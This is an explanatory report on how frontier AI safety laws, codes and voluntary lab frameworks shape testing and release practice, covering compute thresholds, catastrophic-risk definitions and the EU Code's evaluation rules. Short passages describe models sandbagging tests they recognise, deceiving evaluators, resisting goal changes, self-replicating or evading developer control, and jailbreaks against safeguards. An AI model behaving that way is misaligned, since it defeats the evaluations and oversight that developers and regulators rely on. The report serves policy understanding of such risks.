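# How Frontier AI Safety Regulation Affects Engineering Practice at Leading Labs

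## What are frontier AI safety rules, and what did labs already do before them?

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws, codes, orders and agreements through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, though each law defines the term differently. These models are general-purpose, so a single one can write text, produce software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. The companies that build them, often called labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

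Frontier AI safety rules address rare and very large harms. Lawmakers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or that its developers could lose control of it. Several labs had published plans for the same dangers before most of the binding rules existed. Any assessment of whether the rules change engineering practice therefore has to start with what the labs were doing without them.

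### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes the overlapping stages in which developers build a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, images and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Lawmakers use the amount of computation to decide which models a law covers, because it can be measured early. Pretraining also produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. These are worth stealing, so a rule can require the developer to guard them.

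Later training makes this raw model useful. Developers show it worked examples, reward good outputs, and teach it to refuse harmful requests. This training often makes the model more capable, and a rule can require developers to test it again when that happens.

Capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. A model that has the relevant knowledge may still fail a weapons test because it was trained to refuse, so careful testers also examine versions without that training. A rule can require capability evaluations, list the dangers they must cover, or require outsiders to run them.

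The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and decides whether to give the model to its own staff, a few vetted partners or everyone. At this point, a rule can require the developer to publish a risk report or give a government early access, or it can in principle forbid the release. The decision is hardest to reverse when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy them and remove the safeguards. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the company continues to watch for misuse after release, and a rule can require it to report serious incidents.

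### Five kinds of instrument

Governments act on these stages with instruments that vary widely in legal force. A statute is passed by a legislature and can be enforced by public authorities. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest example, and the European Commission, in *AI Act*, calls it the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. The US Congress has passed no equivalent, but California, New York and Illinois have acted on their own.

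The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act words these duties broadly. The EU's Code of Practice sets out specific measures for meeting them. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

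An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. In January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI safety. Trump's own Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. One clause specifies that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing.

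A testing agreement lets a government institute examine a lab's models before release. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

The last group is voluntary commitments, which carry no legal penalty. Many companies make some of these jointly to governments. The two main sets are the White House commitments of 2023 and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the White House set. A company can also make its own commitments in a safety framework, a document that states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The earliest from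 the three leading labs were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*.

An instrument's name is a poor guide to how strongly it binds labs. Under Executive Order 14409, labs' participation is entirely voluntary. Signing the EU's Code is also voluntary, but the duties underlying it bind companies whether or not they sign.

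| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies accept the White House commitments | Voluntary commitment | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Company framework | Anthropic |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | CSIS |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Company framework | OpenAI |
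| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind announces its Frontier Safety Framework | Company framework | Dragan and colleagues |
| 21 May 2024 | Companies sign the Seoul commitments | Voluntary commitment | UK government |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | Statute | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes a stricter bill, SB 1047 | Statute (failed) | CSIS |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice appears | Code of practice | Bengio and colleagues |
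| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Statute | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Statute | CSIS |
| First half of 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI join CAISI's testing agreements | Testing agreement | CSIS |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves SB 315 | Statute | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Executive order | Federal Register |
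| December 2026 | An added AI Act ban, on "nudification" apps, takes effect | Statute | European Commission |

### What the labs promised, and what they were doing

The White House commitments came first. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted them in July 2023, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Under the first four of the eight commitments, companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share what they learned about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. The other four concerned public trust: marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, studying risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

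The commitments were narrower than the announcement suggested. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits its model-specific commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 or anything else the seven companies were selling. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody had the job of checking compliance in the meantime, as the Associated Press noted on the day of the announcement in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Wang and colleagues later scored the companies on public evidence of compliance, and the average was 53%.

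Over the next ten months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a more specific framework. All three use an if-then design, which Anthropic credits to the Alignment Research Center. Under this design, if a test shows that a model has reached a given capability, the lab must have a given protection in place before it goes further.

Anthropic arranged its thresholds as AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning that the model might supply some dangerous information but too unreliably to be of much use. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or would succeed at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: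 cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". One is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

A lab also has to decide when to test, because a model can cross a threshold in the middle of training. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training techniques as if they were extra computation, and also every three months. It aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at about one sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. A model just below that point at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, reaching two thirds of the dangerous level. Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase, with a warning at least sixfold early,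 so its plan guaranteed a smaller margin. OpenAI chose the shortest interval, testing whenever effective compute more than doubled, and gave no figure for a safety margin.

The labs differed more in what they would do after a bad result. Anthropic committed to pausing training if the protections for the next level were not ready. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would further develop only those that scored "high" or lower. It added that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. Google, whose wording was the loosest, would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

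These documents already included many practices that lawmakers later took up. For level 3 models, Anthropic planned to keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, including those from its own staff's use, and to monitor the internal records for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the outside world. It also envisaged limiting risky capabilities to vetted users and telling other labs about incidents. OpenAI planned independent audits of its test results. But each company kept control of both the final decisions and the rules themselves. At OpenAI, an advisory group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the board could approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up.

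Most of this was a plan for future models. Anthropic wrote that its policy did not alter its current products beyond safety practices it already followed, and Google hoped to have its framework working by early 2025. The labs described fewer practices already in place, but those practices are a better baseline than the promises for judging what regulation changed. By September 2023 Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks, had worked with the Alignment Research Center on tests of autonomy, and was running an automated filter on prompts and answers. OpenAI listed system cards (public reports on a model's tests and risks), red-teaming, refusals and monitoring for attempts to bypass safeguards among its existing processes. Google DeepMind had built a set of dangerous-capability tests and tried it on its own models.

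The Seoul commitments spread the if-then design to the rest of the industry. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Meta, xAI, Amazon, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*; others joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The timing suggests that the deadline prompted companies to write frameworks even without a penalty. The frameworks varied in strictness. Meta's, as Bengio and colleagues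 describe it, bars release of a model at its "high" risk level, whereas xAI set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

### Laws that resemble existing practice

Legislators thus had a template to work from. CSIS compared nine texts, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Anthropic had committed to versions of all four in September 2023. CSIS concludes that in the United States, the most demanding bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and mirrored what industry already did.

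The provisions that lawmakers dropped support that reading. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. The signed versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also omit the outside evaluators that drafts of both had required. The copying was incomplete, though, since Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation and the EU Code requires it with exceptions.

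Governments also influenced labs well before the statutes. Anthropic said that it designed its policy in the spirit of emerging proposals in Britain, the EU and the US, and OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting the White House commitments. So even the labs' practices in 2023 don't clearly show what they would have done on their own. Later documents adopt the law's vocabulary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has headings such as "systemic risk acceptance determination", a term from the EU Code. These headings may describe new tests or just rename old ones.

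Laws that require labs to follow their own safety frameworks can also inherit the frameworks' weaknesses, because they constrain a lab only as far as its own wording does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

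Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a law changed a lab's engineering practice. A lab that tested whether its models could help with biological weapons in 2023, under its own policy, can describe the same tests in the framework that California requires and satisfy that part of the law without its engineers doing anything new. The law may still matter if the lab would otherwise have dropped the tests once they became slow or expensive, but a record of compliance would look the same either way.

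## Which models and companies do the rules cover?

A safety rule can directly change how a lab tests a model only if the rule covers that model. Most frontier rules determine coverage by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and ten times higher, 10^26, in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of cyber capability instead of a compute threshold.

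### The EU's two tiers

The lower tier of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the European Commission published a rough test for these in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if training took at least 10^23 FLOP, it can generate language or turn text into images or video, and it can do a wide range of tasks competently. A weather model would probably not qualify, because it has one defined task. According to CSIS, developers in this tier need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

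The Act's evaluation and other safety duties apply only to the upper tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this tier once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can amend the threshold as technology changes. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the figure as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which only "a handful of companies" were then developing.

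That threshold now covers more models than the American one. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and only three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These are outside estimates, so a lab's absence from the list is weak evidence that its models fall below 10^26 FLOP.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model it did not build becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

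### Three states, nearly one definition

California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes. The model must also be a "foundation model", meaning that it is trained on broad data and has a general purpose. A specialised model for designing proteins could therefore exceed 10^26 operations without being covered.

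SB 53 covers two groups of developers. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The first set of duties applies regardless of revenue, although CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers above the threshold. When the law was signed, DLA Piper wrote in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it was likely to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country.

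The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind cannot avoid the heavier duties on the grounds that its own sales are too low. The test works less well for new companies. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties.

SB 53 also appears to leave out most companies that adapt other companies' models. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. A firm that makes small changes to another company's frontier model has not used that much compute.

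The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a new and usually smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. CSIS thinks legislators added the clause because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, removed the clause.

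The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have, so outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that the heavier duties apply to them.

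Illinois uses the same two thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and its provisions take effect in two stages. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor until 2028.

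None of the three states exempts open-weight models. Their definition of deployment includes giving a model to others to modify or copy.

### South Korea and the executive order

South Korea's rules cover a model only if it reaches 10^26 operations and meets further criteria, including being state of the art, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. An ageing model could in principle stop being covered by these rules, whereas it would stay above a fixed compute threshold. The law also applies to foreign companies, and the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American firms to assess compliance before they launch in the country.

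Sources conflict on whether any model met the Korean threshold when officials drafted it. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that none did, yet all three models on Epoch's list above 10^26 had already been released by then. Outsiders can only estimate a model's compute when its developer keeps the figure private.

Executive Order 14409 uses a classified cyber test instead of a compute estimate to determine which models it covers. A model that reaches the test's threshold is a "covered frontier model", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. The director of the National Security Agency designates these models, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

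In August 2026 the administration presented the resulting voluntary framework to leading companies but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models. If so, it does not cover the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan describes as the models that worry Washington most.

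| Rule | Models | Developers | In effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; others by Commission designation | Any size | 2 August 2025 | AI Act Service Desk |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | All; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2026 | AGORA, DLA Piper |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | Developers of such models | 22 January 2026 | ZwillGen, International Trade Administration |
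| Executive Order 14409 | Above a classified cyber threshold; open-weight models reportedly left out | Volunteers | Signed 2 June 2026 | Federal Register, Nolan |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As California, with a link to New York State | As California, with an academic exemption | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois General Assembly |

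### A worked example

A common approximation gives a model's training compute from two numbers, its parameters (the weights) and its training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for every token. It needs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

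Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and less than two fifths of California's. The developer would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26. If it had trained nothing larger, it would have to meet all of the EU's systemic-risk duties but none under California's SB 53. If such a developer started testing for dangerous capabilities, it might be because of the EU's law, but it could not be because of SB 53.

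The formula leaves out training after the first stage, but the state laws count it. If later training made up a fifth of the total, the total would rise to about 4.7 × 10^25, still well below California's threshold. For a model whose first stage took 8.5 × 10^25, the same share would bring the total to about 1.06 × 10^26, and California's law would cover the model.

The example also shows that everyday fine-tuning uses far less compute than the EU's threshold for modifications. A third of 3.8 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a company adapting this model would take on a provider's duties only if it used more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

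### Which harms count

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. According to CSIS, the Code also covers wider social risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower, and New York and Illinois share it. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

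- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The "single incident" condition excludes many small frauds, even if they add up to billions of dollars. The definition also excludes information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The part of the definition that covers cyberattacks requires "no meaningful human oversight", so a gang that directs a model through each stage of a break-in seems to fall outside it, although such misuse is a more familiar danger than a model attacking on its own.

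The executive order has nearly the opposite gap. Its test covers cyber capability, regardless of who or what directs the model, but its text sets no threshold for biology. A model that was excellent at biological design but poor at hacking could stay below the order's threshold.

Manipulation is the clearest example of a risk that the EU Code covers and the state laws leave out. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk therefore doesn't explain why a lab would test for it. The Code may not explain it either, since OpenAI listed persuasion among its tracked risks in 2023, before the Code existed.

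### Why compute is a rough guide to danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that supporters of California's failed SB 1047 chose the 10^26 FLOP threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The research does not identify it as the point where models become dangerous. The threshold's usefulness depends on training compute remaining the main source of new capabilities.

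OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, put that in doubt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at both, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both.

Part of the improvement came from inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model often does better when it has longer to work, but training thresholds don't count this computation. A customer with a large budget could therefore get more dangerous work out of a model than its training compute would suggest. Someone could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold.

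Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because a small model can learn from the answers of one that took far more compute to train. The state laws count the compute a developer uses to modify an earlier model, but they do not mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. New York's discarded clause would have dealt with distillation directly, though CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

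Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, and how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. A model that keeps learning after release would have no obvious final total. States whose laws use identical wording could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another.

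A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers of unremarkable models will cross it as computing gets cheaper. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025) reports a warning from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, that a trigger based on the cost of compute could classify harmless systems as risky and miss smaller models that do cause harm. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he likewise argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

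Developers can measure compute early, and the other main argument for using it is that the alternatives are worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better technical measure, and they point out that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would reward developers for not looking for them. The most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed today's compute thresholds anyway.

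Compute therefore makes sense as a first filter if officials can add the models it misses. The Commission can do this. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Regulating companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. Their illustrative rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and regulators often supervise the institution, and contrast it with medicines, where regulators approve each drug.

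A company-wide rule can cover dangers that do not belong to any single model. For example, a lab might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems, or combine two models that are each fairly safe alone but dangerous together. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as new, because the company could report major capabilities at regular intervals, whichever model they appeared in.

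A company could try to avoid a spending-based rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that regulators would notice the split. They admit that they have no very good solution if dangerous capabilities spread to small firms, which a rule for big spenders would miss. DeepSeek-R1 shows why this matters, with a reported training cost of about $6 million, although the spending behind it seems to have been much higher.

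The state laws already combine the two approaches. A company's revenue determines whether it needs a safety framework, and the framework must cover company-wide matters such as internal governance. But the framework only has to apply to the company's frontier models. OpenAI could be subject to all the heavier duties in California's SB 53 and still not have to assess a small reasoning model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU can cover such a model by designating it as a systemic-risk model.

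### Do developers design around the thresholds?

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to keep models just below a threshold, especially while the counting method is open to dispute. They give no example of a lab doing so.

The compute estimates do not show whether companies keep models below 10^26 to avoid regulation. Epoch's list has far more models below that threshold than above it, but we would expect this even without the rules, since larger training runs cost more. Small reasoning models are also commercially useful because they are cheaper to run. OpenAI released o1-mini before any state law with a 10^26 threshold took effect, so avoiding such a law is unlikely to explain its size.

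Better evidence would be a cluster of models just under the compute threshold that appeared only after the laws did, or internal records showing that a lab ended a training run early to stay below it. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a cluster while developers keep their compute figures private. However, SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered when it recommends new definitions.

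## What must labs test before release, and has their testing changed?

Governments differ widely in what they require developers to assess before releasing a model. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a process for assessing risk but leaves the choice of tests to the developer. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their own assessments, and from 2028 Illinois will also make them hire an auditor. China sets pass marks for the content of a model's answers.

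### Risk assessment under the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for systemic-risk models. In July 2025, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put such a model on the EU market. During development, they also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute grows by a set amount.

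The full assessment begins with a list of risks. Every signatory must include the four risks named in the Code, then look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The definitions of the named risks determine what a lab has to look for. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that talked one customer into a bad purchase would not fit that definition.

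For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One for biological weapons might involve a biology graduate who asks the model to plan an experiment and then to work out why a step failed. Under the Code, the developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. The scenarios affect the later tests, because the testers' skills have to match those of the people described.

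The developer then gathers evidence. Some of it is independent of the model, such as past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews. The rest comes from evaluations, which can be question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming or uplift studies (comparisons of how well people do a task with and without the model's help). Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A rating such as "moderate" is enough, though the Code also allows ranges of percentages and of damage in euros.

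Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, its safety framework must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the safeguards may fail, or the model may improve after the assessment. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It must add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment.

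The Code uses the same if-then design as the labs' 2023 frameworks and shares one of their weaknesses, the lack of a maximum level of risk. Two labs could get identical results on a biology test but reach opposite decisions because they set their risk tiers differently. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their tiers, but they would now have to justify them to a regulator.

Developers send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. In it, they explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what would overturn that judgement, and how they decided to proceed. They also give every evaluation result that matters for understanding the risks, describe how testers ran and scored each evaluation, and compare the scores with human performance where possible. They must attach at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each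 relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which makes it harder to show the regulator only the flattering ones.

Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, so the Code does not require the Office's approval before release. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

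### How hard testers must try

A test can miss a dangerous capability if the testers write poor prompts, allow too little time or leave out tools that an attacker would have. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". The Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the way customers are likely to use it. For example, a lab that plans to sell its model as a coding agent could not rely only on tests in an ordinary chat window.

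The number of attempts shows how much these choices matter. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that completes a hacking task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and an 88% chance in twenty. A lab that reported only the single-try figure would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Repeated tries help a hacker, who knows at once when an attempt has worked. Applying the same calculation to some biological tasks would overstate the risk, because a novice with five different laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is right.

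Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) can help reveal an ability that a model does not show when asked.

The Code is unusually specific about what evaluation teams need. Their members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, for which a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field counts as evidence. The teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate:

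- its internal activations and its chains of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant training data and the results of past evaluations.

They also need enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to find software faults or refusals that artificially lower the scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is not a strict minimum, but the AI Office can use it as a benchmark to question a lab that allowed only a week.

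The evaluations must meet three standards of rigour. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, with large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. External validity means that the result is informative about the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Developers must also test their safeguards against attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). This testing must be more thorough the more their case for release relies on those safeguards. For example, a lab that accepts a model only because its filters block biology questions needs strong evidence that the filters work.

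### When labs can do without outside evaluators

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. These evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. The lab chooses the evaluators, but it must explain the choice in the Model Report and include any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality allows. The lab needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers.

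A lab can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The lab must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and nothing else known about the new model may suggest a material increase in risk. Any model on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's process, provided the lab knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

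This exemption is more useful for smaller and cheaper models than for a lab's new flagship, which should rarely qualify because it usually outscores earlier models. However, it applies to each risk separately, so a model that was much better at hacking but no better at biology might need outside testing only for hacking.

The Code also excuses a lab that looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The lab has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable because few organisations can do this work, but a lab could also fail to find anyone because it offered unattractive terms. The lab must explain in its Model Report why either exception applied, so the AI Office can object, although the model may already be on sale by then.

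### What California requires labs to publish

SB 53 governs what a developer discloses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer.

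Large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow their safety framework.

The law does not specify which tests to run, how long to run them or how hard testers must try to elicit a capability. A lab could satisfy the item on outside evaluators by stating that it used none. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so a lab that already published detailed cards might have had little to add.

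SB 53 affects testing mainly through the safety framework. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a developer that promises a biological test before release breaks the law if it skips the test. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

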